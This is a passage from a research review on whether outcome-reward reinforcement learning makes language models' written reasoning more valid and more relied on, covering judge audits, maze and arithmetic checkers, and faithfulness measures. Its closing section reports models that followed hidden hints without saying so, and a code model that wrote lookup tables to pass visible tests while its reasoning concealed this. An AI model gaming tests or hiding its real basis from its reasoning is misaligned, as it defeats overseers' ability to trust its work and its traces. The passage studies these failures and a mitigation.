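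Wen and colleagues ran one test of trace quality that did not depend on a judge. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on traces from different stages of training, all for the same set of problems, and tested the copies on AIME. Traces from later stages produced more accurate copies, and a copy trained on the final model's traces roughly matched that model's single-attempt accuracy. Later traces were generally better to train on even when the judge had found errors in them. Their advantage could come as easily from a habit of checking work or trying a second method as from a higher rate of valid steps.

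### Error types in grade-school problems

Samineni and colleagues ran a smaller audit with a more explicit list of errors. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that mostly take two to eight steps of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o served as the judge. It translated each response into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements and inferences, and then assigned error labels from four categories:

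- **False premise:** the response misreads the problem or assumes something it does not say, such as treating a monthly salary as annual.
- **False rule:** it applies the wrong operation, draws an invalid inference or skips a necessary step.
- **Calculator error:** it gets a sum wrong, such as 5 × 6 = 10.
- **Format error:** it does not put the final answer in a box.

A response counts as coherent if it has a right answer and no errors. When the models had several attempts at a problem, one coherent response was enough for the result to count as coherent. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85 percent of its results were coherent, compared with 0 percent for the base model. On problems that both models solved, up to 96 percent of the trained model's results were coherent, consistently more than the base model's.

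The first comparison provides almost no evidence about the effect of training. Only right answers can count as coherent, so the base model scores 0 percent on every problem it gets wrong, even if its only error is a slip in the last of eight steps. The 85 percent figure does mean that the judge saw no error in the traces for most of the newly solved problems. Missing baselines are a common problem. In a logic task, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that 94.6 percent of the steps behind right answers were logically entailed after outcome-only training, but it gives no corresponding figure from before training.

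The second comparison is fairer because it uses only problems that both models answered correctly. But these are also the easiest problems, and the result depends on a weak judge, GPT-4o. When Samineni and colleagues tested GPT-4o on human-labelled responses, 100 without errors and 25 with each type of error, its accuracy was 57.8 percent. If each response counts equally, a judge that called every response error-free would have scored 50 percent.

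Part of the problem was that the judge often overlooked format errors, since the answer box disappears in the translation into logic. It was also prompted not to flag an error when in doubt, which could have hidden real flaws in both models' traces. The comparison could still be informative if the judge made the same mistakes on both models, but Samineni and colleagues do not report its accuracy separately for each. Their result is some evidence that visible errors became rarer, but only weak evidence about how common they were.

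### What the judges miss

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, later gave Wen and colleagues' judge a harder test. They took 720 solutions with right answers, written by two newer Qwen models, and made four damaged copies of each. In the first copy, they changed a single number in the middle of the reasoning. In the second, they deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and put the answer back at the end. In the third, they left the reasoning intact but made the final answer wrong. In the fourth, they substituted the same kind of wrong answer wherever the right value appeared. They gave all the versions to the original judge and two larger ones, using essentially Wen and colleagues' prompt and taking the majority of three votes.

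| Solutions approved (%) | Original judge | Qwen3.6 | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 98 | 93 |
| One number changed mid-trace | 92 | 98 | 93 |
| Last quarter deleted | 87 | 92 | 85 |
| Wrong final answer only | 71 | 34 | 18 |
| Wrong answer throughout | 62 | 54 | 25 |

None of the judges reacted to the changed number. The two larger judges reacted strongly to a wrong final answer, but less so when the same wrong value ran through the whole trace, although that version contains more errors. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges mainly check whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. The original judge approved most wrong answers in both versions. This leniency can't inflate CoT-Pass@K, because a program has already removed the traces with wrong answers, but it makes the judge's approval of the remaining traces less reassuring.

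However, the changed number is a fairly weak test. The solutions to the competition problems were typically more than 10,000 tokens long, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered value. If later steps use the original number, a reader might reasonably treat the change as a typo. Missing it is less serious than missing the false counts in the octagon problem, which the original judge caught.

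The judges also rejected many unedited traces. Taşaltı and colleagues applied CoT-Pass@K to four Qwen2.5 models, including the base model from the original audit, on competition problems in three languages. Qwen3.6 approved about 62 percent of these models' traces with right answers, compared with about 95 percent of those from newer Qwen and Gemma models. Across four judges, including the original one, the average difference between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 for the Qwen2.5 models ranged from 19.7 to 21.5 points. Taşaltı and colleagues point out that judges can agree because they share a weakness. But a judge that checked only whether a trace ended in its stated answer would have approved nearly all of these traces. Most likely, the judges detect gross failures, which are common in the older models' traces, but miss small errors in otherwise orderly reasoning.

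On this reading, Wen and colleagues' main result probably reflects a real decline in gross failures but gives little information about subtle ones. The audit by Taşaltı and colleagues cannot settle the matter because it did not include DAPO-Qwen-32B or any matched pair of models from before and after outcome-rewarded training.

Repeated voting doesn't solve the problem. Wen and colleagues reason that if a judge wrongly approves a flawed trace one time in five, requiring three unanimous approvals would let through only one in 125. This holds only if the three mistakes are independent, and a judge that cannot detect a certain kind of error will miss it every time. Under the unanimous rule, their judge rejected most of the intact solutions, approving only 36 percent of them, yet it approved 42 percent of those with a changed number.

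Even stronger judges may miss reasoning errors. Taşaltı and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues in which frontier models judged solutions that had correct answers but invalid reasoning, and rated up to half of them flawless.

### How an audit can create or hide an improvement

The effect of judge error is easy to work out. If v is the true share of valid traces, s the chance that the judge approves a valid trace and f the chance that it approves a flawed one, then

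measured share = s × v + f × (1 − v).

Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of valid traces (s = 0.9) and 70 percent of flawed ones (f = 0.7). If training raises the valid share from 40 to 60 percent, the measured share rises only from 78 to 82 percent. The measured share can also rise when the valid share does not. If the valid share stays at 40 percent and s stays at 0.9, but training makes flaws harder to spot and f rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the measured share rises from 54 to 72 percent. Researchers can rule out this kind of false improvement only by measuring the judge's error rates separately on traces from before and after training, preferably against human graders.

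Trace length can also bias an audit, because a judge that reaches its output limit before giving a verdict cannot approve the trace. In Taşaltı and colleagues' tests, one judge, Gemma 4, reached this limit on 33 to 54 percent of its attempts to grade the newer Qwen models' traces on competition problems. Training often lengthens traces, which can make them look worse than they are.

Selecting traces with right answers changes which problems an audit covers, as the earlier example of 100 problems showed. CoT-Pass@K has a further weakness at large K, because one approved trace is enough for a problem to count as solved. Suppose that, for both models, each trace with a right answer has a 50 percent chance of approval. A problem with two right answers among 1,024 attempts has a 75 percent chance of at least one approval, while a problem with twenty is almost certain to get one. A trained model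 can therefore score higher on CoT-Pass@K by being right more often, even if its successful traces are no better.

The Qwen2.5 models usually had at most eight right answers in 64 attempts at the problems they solved, and in 80 of 116 such cases the judge rejected them all. The newer models usually had at least 33, and the judge rejected them all in only 1 of 287 cases. Part of the difference remained when Taşaltı and colleagues compared problems with equal numbers of right answers. With one or two right answers, the judge approved at least one trace in 24 percent of cases for the older models and 68 percent for the newer ones. A similar comparison between Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B would show how much of the AIME gap comes from better traces. The rising share of approved traces in Wen and colleagues' training run is better evidence of improvement than the gap at K = 1,024, because having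 more right answers doesn't by itself raise that share.

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, can also bias the result in either direction. A base model that has memorized only the answer to a problem may give it with a poor derivation. Its approved share then starts unusually low, and training that gets it to work the problem out will seem more beneficial than it would on new problems. If the base model has memorized the whole solution, it can recite valid steps from the start, leaving nothing for training to improve. Wen and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the weak effect on MATH-500 and AMC23, along with the problems being easy.

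Of the tests, AIME 2025 is the least likely to be affected by memorized answers, because the exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The gap was widest on this exam, so memorization is unlikely to explain it. But the exam has only 30 problems, so a difference of ten percentage points is just three problems.

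## Tasks in which a program can check every step

Mazes, planning puzzles and synthetic arithmetic do not need a model judge. The program that generates each problem encodes which steps a sound solution can contain. If a model writes its steps in a fixed format, a second program can replay them and flag the first one that breaks a rule. This program applies the same rules before and after training, and confident wording does not affect its results. For word problems in ordinary English, Samineni and colleagues could measure only coherence, using a judge. A program can test whether steps are valid, but only as its rules define validity.

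### How a checker follows a search

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path between two cells of a 30-by-30 grid where some cells are walls. Before giving the path, the models wrote out a search in the style of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths.

A* keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored from, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. At each turn it picks the open cell with the lowest sum of the steps taken to get there and the estimated steps remaining. It moves that cell to the closed list and adds the cell's free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it can read off the path.

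The trace records these operations one by one. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the entry "create 1 4 c1 c2" means that cell (1, 4) was added to the open list, one step from the start (c1) and an estimated two from the goal (c2). A matching "close" entry later records the cell's move to the closed list.

The checker reads the trace from the beginning and keeps its own copy of the open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if an entry is malformed, enters a wall, adds a cell that doesn't border the last closed one, or closes a cell that is already closed or was never on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never closes the goal, or that leads to a different path from the model's answer. It is more lenient than A* in that it does not test whether the search was optimal, but it would reject a sensible search that used another method.

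### Mazes before and after GRPO

Valmeekam and colleagues trained two models of about 380 million parameters from random weights, each on 500,000 solved mazes. One model was trained on loop-free mazes made by Wilson's algorithm. The other was trained on cave-like mazes with randomly placed walls, where loops can occur. Every training trace was a valid search. They then applied GRPO to each model, using 10,000 new mazes of the same type, and tested saved copies (checkpoints) on 1,000 mazes of each type.

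The table gives the results for each model on its own type of maze. The last column, the product of the two before it, is the share of all test mazes for which the model gave both a correct path and a valid trace.

| Model | GRPO checkpoint | Right paths (%) | Valid traces among right paths (%) | Right path and valid trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 0 | 79.9 | 97.1 | 78 |
| Wilson | 70 | 88.9 | 97.9 | 87 |
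| Wilson | 140 | 89.6 | 98.2 | 88 |
| Cave | 0 | 56.2 | 81.1 | 46 |
| Cave | 70 | 82.4 | 65.3 | 54 |
| Cave | 140 | 89.1 | 43.4 | 39 |

Accuracy rose in both models, but validity fell sharply in the cave model. Up to checkpoint 70, newly solved mazes could account for the fall, as they may have been harder and the model was producing more valid solutions overall than before. They cannot explain the fall in the second half of training, when the share of mazes with a right path and a valid trace dropped from 54 to 39 percent. By then the model was writing invalid traces for mazes it had earlier solved with valid ones. On the four other types of maze tested, the share of the cave model's right paths that had valid traces also fell, from 85–93 percent to 46–52 percent.

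Across all five types of maze, the share of the cave model's traces whose first error was closing a cell not on the open list rose from 18 to 40 percent, while malformed entries and attempts to enter a wall became less common. The model may have stopped writing "create" entries for some of the cells it later used, or it may have been jumping to unrelated parts of the maze. The error counts don't show which, and a human reader would forgive missing entries much more readily than jumps.

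Valmeekam and colleagues conclude in their abstract that GRPO did not improve validity. In their figures, the Wilson model's validity rises slightly, from 97.1 to 98.2 percent, but this could easily be noise, since elsewhere in the paper they report the starting figure as 97.7 percent. The model also had little room to improve, because so few of its traces were invalid before GRPO.

### Why the two models diverged

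A second experiment suggests a reason. Valmeekam and colleagues trained further models on the same mazes and paths but shuffled the traces between problems, so that each maze was paired with a search through a different maze. These "swapped" models never wrote a valid trace, but the swapped Wilson model found 83.3 percent of paths, slightly more than the model trained with valid traces. A model trained without traces found only 10 percent. On cave mazes, the swapped model found 89.1 percent, against 56.2 percent for the model with valid traces. After GRPO, the two swapped models found 99.5 and 98.5 percent of paths and still wrote no valid traces.

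So these small models needed to write something before the path, but it didn't have to be a search of the maze they were solving. On cave mazes, writing a proper search even seems to have hurt performance. Barzilai and colleagues showed that outcome rewards promote a step only if it makes success more likely. Their theory would therefore predict that valid searching declines on cave mazes and changes little on Wilson mazes, where the two kinds of trace did about equally well. The results match, but the evidence is indirect because it compares separately trained models, whereas the theory concerns the success rates of valid and invalid traces written by the same model.

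Models trained on a mixture of swapped and unswapped traces come closer to that comparison. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes with a quarter, half or three quarters of the traces swapped, then applied GRPO to each model.

| Swapped traces in training data | Right paths, before and after GRPO (%) | Valid traces among right paths, before and after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
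| One quarter | 64.7 → 82.5 | 84.9 → 91.9 |
| One half | 61.8 → 87.9 | 81.2 → 73.6 |
| Three quarters | 60.0 → 91.2 | 30.3 → 13.2 |

The same reward on the same kind of maze made valid traces more dominant in one model and less dominant in the other two. This resembles Barzilai and colleagues' example, in which training drives two base models towards different methods depending on where they start. The half-swapped model is a less clear case, because its valid solutions still rose from about 50 to 65 percent of all mazes, although its invalid ones grew faster.

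Valmeekam and colleagues report only one GRPO run for each starting model. They trained the cave base model a second time from different random weights but give no GRPO results for that copy. The change in the cave model is large and consistent across maze types, so its direction is hard to doubt, but whether a repeat run would also end near 43 percent is unknown.

### Invalid steps without outcome rewards

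Even before GRPO training, nearly a fifth of the cave model's correct paths came after an invalid trace. Outcome rewards can't have caused those errors, because until then the model had only been trained to imitate valid examples.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, studied this effect in arithmetic without reinforcement learning. They used iGSM, a program that generates grade-school word problems, each with a graph of which quantities depend on which. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the gut). A salt marsh has three more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The problem also includes an irrelevant fact about walruses. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has.

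All iGSM arithmetic is modulo 23, so a result of 39 becomes 16. The correct trace defines five quantities in order.

| Symbol | Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea per manatee | 18 |
| A | Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + w = 21 |
| Q | Salivary glands per manatee | A = 21 |
| m | Organs per manatee | Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 |
| z | Organs per salt marsh | A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 |

The checker tests whether every symbol was defined earlier, whether every calculation uses exactly the inputs that the dependency graph specifies, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question.

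Suppose a model writes the fourth step as m = A + w = 21 + 18 = 16. The arithmetic is correct, and the final answer is still 14. But the step adds the number of manatees in a marsh to the number of ilea in a manatee, which makes no sense as a count of organs. It gives the right value only because A and Q are both 21. The dependency test compares the quantities themselves, not their values, so it rejects the step.

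Puduppully and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model entirely on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. On test problems with 15 operations, only 0.5 percent of the model's correct answers came with invalid traces. That share rose to 7.5 percent at 20 operations and 31.6 percent at 23, the hardest level. Training for twice as long made little difference.

At that hardest level, the model gave 2,376 right answers, 750 of them with invalid traces. Just under half of the invalid traces had faults that could be seen without looking at the problem, mostly undefined symbols or other text that the checker couldn't parse. The remaining 384 passed every test of form and arithmetic and failed only when compared with the problem's dependencies. Nearly all of these used a wrong input somewhere, as in the manatee example. None of the 750 was rejected for a wrong sum, so a checker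 that only verified calculations would have passed more than half of them.

The modular arithmetic probably inflates these figures. When a trace reached the right answer from a wrong input, the most common reason was that two different quantities had the same value, which happens often with only 23 possible values. The next most common was a later multiplication by zero, which cancels the effect of any earlier mistake. Both would be rarer in ordinary arithmetic. On the other hand, the checker ignores which operation combines the inputs, so it would also accept a trace that used the wrong one, such as multiplying the number of glands by the number of ilea.

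Traces are also less often valid on harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a Wilson model on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, again without reinforcement learning. On new mazes in that range, 87.9 percent of the model's correct paths had valid traces. On mazes that needed searches of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, 51.8 percent did.

Invalid steps behind right answers are therefore not enough by themselves to show that a model was trained on outcome rewards. Grading only the finished model also can't show whether training caused its errors. That requires grading the model before and after training with the same checker, and preferably on the same problems, because the share of right answers with valid steps can fall just because the model now solves harder problems.

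Puduppully and colleagues also deliberately damaged the training traces. When they scrambled the words in the first tenth of each trace's sentences, the resulting model was about as accurate as the original, even on the hardest problems, but none of its traces passed the checker. Swapping whole traces between problems did much more harm than it had in the mazes. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy fell from 58 percent to 17 percent, about what a model would get by always answering zero. So most of the trace has to concern the right problem in long arithmetic, and outcome rewards should therefore favour valid steps more strongly than in the mazes. Puduppully and colleagues did not test this prediction with GRPO.

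### Arithmetic with outcome rewards

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) applied GRPO to problems closely related to those in iGSM. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with two to ten operations. Their checker converts each written solution into a dependency graph and compares every quantity, its inputs and its value with the correct graph. A solution counts as correct only if all of these match and the final answer is right.

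On problems with two to ten operations, GRPO raised the rate of solving a problem in one attempt but not the rate of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so the models became more reliable on problems they could already solve. On longer problems, it also raised the 128-attempt rate, by up to 42 points, when the training problems were just beyond the base model's usual range. Training on problems far outside that range did not bring the same gains. Outcome rewards therefore enabled the models to produce fully valid solutions to problems for which the base model had almost never produced one.

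This result is better than the cave model's, but the two studies measure different things. Zhang and colleagues' strict success rate corresponds to the last column of the first maze table, where the cave model also improved at first. That rate doesn't show what share of right answers had invalid traces, or whether that share grew. A model can produce more valid solutions and also more right answers with invalid traces, as the half-swapped maze model did.

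Work by Ran-Milo and colleagues on a chain-following task suggests that outcome rewards should improve validity when a model needs valid steps to reach the answer. They prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every instance of the task in a single step. The model has to work along the chain in writing, and outcome rewards teach their small transformer to do so link by link. The maze models did not need valid steps in the same way, because they could succeed even when they wrote out a search of the wrong maze.

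### From formal traces to prose

The maze results show that outcome rewards can raise accuracy while nearly halving the share of right answers that come with valid traces. Judge error cannot explain this, so it is firmer evidence of harm than any audit of prose. But neither the 43 percent nor the 31.6 percent is a sensible estimate for a large model writing English, and Puduppully and colleagues say that extrapolating directly to frontier systems is unwarranted.

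The small models were trained on only one format, with traces that were either valid or deliberately damaged. A large base model has been trained on many kinds of explanation, good and bad, and often writes flawed traces of its own, so outcome training has far more to improve. Before outcome training, Wen and colleagues' model often reached right answers through flawed traces, whereas the Wilson model almost never did. The standards also differ, since a maze checker fails a trace for one missing entry, while a reader of prose will accept a skipped step if it is easy to fill in.

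Formal checks can be applied to some problems stated in English. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a model facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model argues for each possible answer and, for "true" and "false", also writes a proof in Lean 4, a language whose proofs a program can verify. Lean doesn't check the English arguments, and the argument for "unknown" has no formal proof. The training also rewards valid proofs directly, so it can't isolate the effect of rewarding final answers.

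Valmeekam and colleagues came closest to connecting the maze experiments to pretrained language models when they tested Qwen3-8B, which is about twenty times the size of their maze models. They fine-tuned it on A* searches written as English sentences, which a program can still check because the sentences follow a template. On Wilson mazes, every path was right and every trace was valid. On unfamiliar mazes with open chambers and loops, 53.4 percent of paths were right, and only a third of those had valid traces. The larger model also needed the trace less. When trained to give the path alone, it solved 99.7 percent of Wilson mazes, compared with 10 percent for the small model.

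These results all come from supervised fine-tuning. Valmeekam and colleagues report no GRPO run on the 8-billion-parameter model, although they already have the model, the mazes and the checker. Running one and checking the traces at regular intervals would show whether the cave model's decline also occurs in a model that was trained on English before it was trained to search.

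## Whether training makes the answer depend on the written steps

Checking whether the written steps are valid can't show whether the model's answer depended on them. Yu and colleagues tested for this dependence by measuring the steps' causal importance and sufficiency before and after outcome-only training on 40 kinds of puzzle.

### Two measurements, worked through

For causal importance, let p(k) be the probability of the model's eventual answer if it has to answer after only k tokens of its trace, and p(T) the probability after all T tokens. Yu and colleagues compare the two using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the eventual answer and anything else. The score is the average over all the cuts:

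causal importance = (1/T) × [JS(p(1), p(T)) + JS(p(2), p(T)) + … + JS(p(T), p(T))]

With base-2 logarithms, JS ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a model writes two four-token traces and is certain of its answer at the end of each.

| Tokens kept | Trace A: probability of eventual answer | Trace A: JS | Trace B: probability of eventual answer | Trace B: JS |
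|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.46 | | 0.01 |

In trace A the model reaches its answer by writing. In trace B it had all but decided after one token.

The average also depends on how much the model writes after it has found the answer. If a model works out the answer in the first tenth of a trace and spends the rest checking it, its score can be no more than about 0.1, even if it could never have answered without that first tenth. *Drop the Act* (2026) calls the steps after this point "reasoning theater" and describes a training method that filters them out, using a scorer that reads the model's internal state. A low causal importance score therefore doesn't always mean that the model had the answer before it started reasoning.

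Sufficiency can be illustrated with a question that asks for the matrix with rows 1 2 and 3 4, rotated 90 degrees clockwise. One trace reads, "Transposing gives rows 1 3 and 2 4. Reversing each row gives 3 1 and 4 2." After the answer, 3 1 and 4 2, is deleted, the outside reader, GPT-4o-mini, can still reverse the two rows whether or not it sees the question, so the trace passes. Another trace reads, "Transpose the matrix, then reverse each row." GPT-4o-mini can carry out this plan if it sees the question. Otherwise it has no numbers to work on, so the trace fails even though the plan is correct. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini hardly changed the results.

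### Results on forty tasks

The puzzles come from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 tasks that a program can score. Yu and colleagues chose mostly tasks that Qwen2.5-3B could already solve some of the time, including geometry, ciphers, small sudokus and matrix operations. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2-3B. They ran GRPO separately for each task, with 20,000 examples and a limit of 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

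In Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Outcome rewards did not consistently raise or lower either measure, and the starting point mattered a good deal. Tasks that began with low scores rarely improved, which fits the idea of vestigial reasoning.

Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63 percent of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all tasks, larger gains in accuracy went with larger gains in sufficiency (a rank correlation of 0.57) but had no significant relationship with causal importance.

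Training changed the traces differently from task to task. In a geometry task that asks for a triangle's orthocentre, the point where its three altitudes meet, the trained model worked out slopes, wrote equations for the lines and solved for their intersection. In the matrix task, which asks for a series of operations such as mirroring and cropping, the traces shrank to a list of what the model was about to do, with no intermediate matrices. Accuracy still improved, so the model had either learned to do the work without writing it down or found a shortcut that avoided some of it. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2-3B's trace on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, ended up as the words "reasoning process here", copied from the template in the prompt.

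Results varied with model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter model, sufficiency generally rose, but causal importance stayed near zero on some tasks. Even the geometry result seems to depend on the model. In their appendix, Yu and colleagues describe a run in which the geometry trace shrank to an instruction to use the formula for the orthocentre. They attribute this run to the 3-billion-parameter model, but that contradicts their main results, so they probably mean the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

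The results were much better on harder mathematics. On the most difficult level of the MATH problems, training raised accuracy from 11 to 56 percent, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The accuracy gain was 45 points, so the 50-point threshold is specific to the ReasoningGym tasks.

### Training with no trace at all

If a model doesn't need its trace, it should learn just as well without one. Yu and colleagues tested this by training separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B that had to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies were on average about 5 points more accurate than the ones that wrote traces. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the copies that wrote traces were 18 points more accurate.

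This is good evidence that the low scores identify tasks where writing wasn't helping. The copies with traces probably solved the puzzles in the same way as the copies without them, because their traces had low causal importance, but this is not proven. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) cites a similar finding from image classification, that reinforcement learning without written thinking can beat reinforcement learning with it, especially in smaller models.

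A control like this only works if the model can't write its reasoning somewhere else. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched off, and the models began to reason in their ordinary responses. As Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 17 to 43 percent, its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Yu and colleagues prevented this by starting the answer field straight after the question and forbidding any explanation. The Qwen3 result also suggests that outcome rewards can strongly favour written reasoning when a model can already use it.

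### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks on which both measures had ended close to zero, and fine-tuned the model on a few example traces before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the examples as if teaching a student. The model learned to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. The table gives approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

| Example traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
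|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30 percent without examples and reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets of them. So written reasoning could help on these tasks, but outcome rewards alone had not taught the model to write useful reasoning. This fits Barzilai and colleagues' analysis, in which learning becomes very slow if the base model hardly ever takes the correct steps.

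The other remedy needs no examples. Yu and colleagues added either the sufficiency score or a less compute-intensive version of causal importance, calculated at ten cuts, to the outcome reward. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three further runs with the causal-importance reward also matched the usual final accuracy, though learning was slower at first. Greater dependence on the trace evidently doesn't raise accuracy by itself, so the gain from o3-mini's examples probably came from the methods the model learned from them.

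A model could score well on sufficiency by copying the question into its trace. Yu and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test that deletes paraphrases of the question, and the scores still rose. But such rewards may not work everywhere. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, found that reasoning often became less faithful during reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers with a consistent trace, the models ended up relying on shortcuts.

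### Used steps can be wrong, and unused steps right

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the trained MATH model is asked for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square of area 4.5. The trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region. The triangle's area is ½ × 6 × 1.5, which also happens to be 4.5, so the answer is right. Yu and colleagues present the trace as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning, and an outside reader could recover the answer from it.

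The added rewards also had mixed effects on validity. When asked to rotate a matrix clockwise, the model trained only on outcomes proposed transposing it and reversing the order of the rows, which rotates it anticlockwise. The model with the sufficiency reward reversed each row instead, wrote out both matrices and got the right result. But on a puzzle about the fewest swaps needed to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, the model with the causal-importance reward wrote two lists of apparently arbitrary numbers and answered 557, which may well have depended on those lists.

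A step that the model didn't use may still be correct. A student who knows a result by heart can write a proper proof of it, and that proof is just as useful to a reader who only wants to check the result. Steps that had little effect on the answer are a much bigger problem for someone who reads them to find out why the model acted as it did.

The low scores also come from fairly small models on puzzles that they can often solve without writing anything. This is harder to do on problems that take thousands of tokens of work. But larger models can also solve more without written steps. Qwen3-8B, for example, solved almost every loop-free maze without a trace. We therefore can't infer from the ReasoningGym results how often a large model's answer depends on its trace.

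### Do other studies agree?

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, conclude that RLVR strengthens the causal role of reasoning, which appears to be the opposite conclusion. They trained one of the same models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on six mathematics and logic tasks. In one test they replaced the model's reasoning with random reasoning and measured how much accuracy it lost. In another they added a wrong suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is w". They called the result ideal if replacing the reasoning had a significant effect and adding the suggestion did not.

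The number of ideal tasks rose from one to four because the wrong suggestion stopped having a significant effect on some tasks. The average effect of replacing the reasoning changed little, from 61.2 to 58.7 percent. Training made the model harder to mislead but did not, on average, make its answers depend more on its reasoning, which is close to what Yu and colleagues found.

Fu and colleagues also trained the base model, which had not been instruction-tuned, and its dependence on the written steps did increase. Averaged over the same six tasks, the effect of replacing the reasoning rose from about 41 to 65 percent. Most of this increase came from arithmetic. On addition, the effect rose from 5 to 98 percent. Yu and colleagues started only from instruction-tuned models, so they could not have seen this kind of gain.

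Replacing a model's trace can also measure how easily the model is misled, which is different from how much it needs to write. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, trained models to assess an image in writing and then score its quality. They gave each model a trace it had written for a different image and checked how well its scores still correlated with human ratings.

| Model | Own trace | Trace for another image |
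|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 7B after training | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 32B before training | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 32B after training | 0.82 | 0.39 |

After training, models of both sizes depended less on their traces, and the drop was much larger in the smaller model. But the traces became more informative. When the untrained 7B model received the trained model's traces for the same images, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88.

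The untrained model didn't need its own traces either, since replacing them with meaningless filler slightly improved its scores. Much of the fall in dependence may therefore be resistance to misleading text, which is an improvement in a model that also receives the image as input.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) planted a flawed argument at the start of the trace. A model passed if the argument changed its reasoning or answer and the model explained any change of position. In the MiMo-7B family, the pass rate was 60.1 percent after SFT and 46.3 percent after SFT followed by RLVR. In Olmo-3-7B, the rates were 61.4 and 50.9 percent. RLVR applied directly to the MiMo base model barely changed the pass rate.

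The lower pass rates in Han and colleagues' tests are stronger evidence of less coherent traces than of answers that no longer depend on the traces. Most failures across the models they tested were unexplained changes of position, as when a model drops the planted mistake and gives its own answer without comment. A model can do this and still depend on the reasoning it wrote after the planted text. The lower pass rates therefore don't clearly contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that RLVR raises both of their measures after a little SFT.

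### When the prompt offers a shortcut

Training most clearly weakens the answer's dependence on the written steps in tasks where the prompt contains an easier route to the reward. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) gave Gemma 3 1B arithmetic problems with a guess from "a Stanford professor" that was right 75 percent of the time. During ordinary outcome training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its traces seldom mentioned them. Jia and colleagues then changed the guess either in the prompt or where it appeared in the trace. As training went on, the answer became more sensitive to changes in the prompt relative to changes in the trace.

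A similar pattern appeared in code repair, where the reward depended on tests the model could see. Gemma 3 4B learned to write lookup tables of the expected outputs instead of fixing the bugs. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 percent of the hidden ones. Its written reasoning almost never revealed the lookup tables.

To address this, Jia and colleagues kept the same reward but changed the update so that only positions in the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. The code model still cheated, but the cheating was visible in its traces far more often. On ordinary mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B was as accurate with this method as with standard training.

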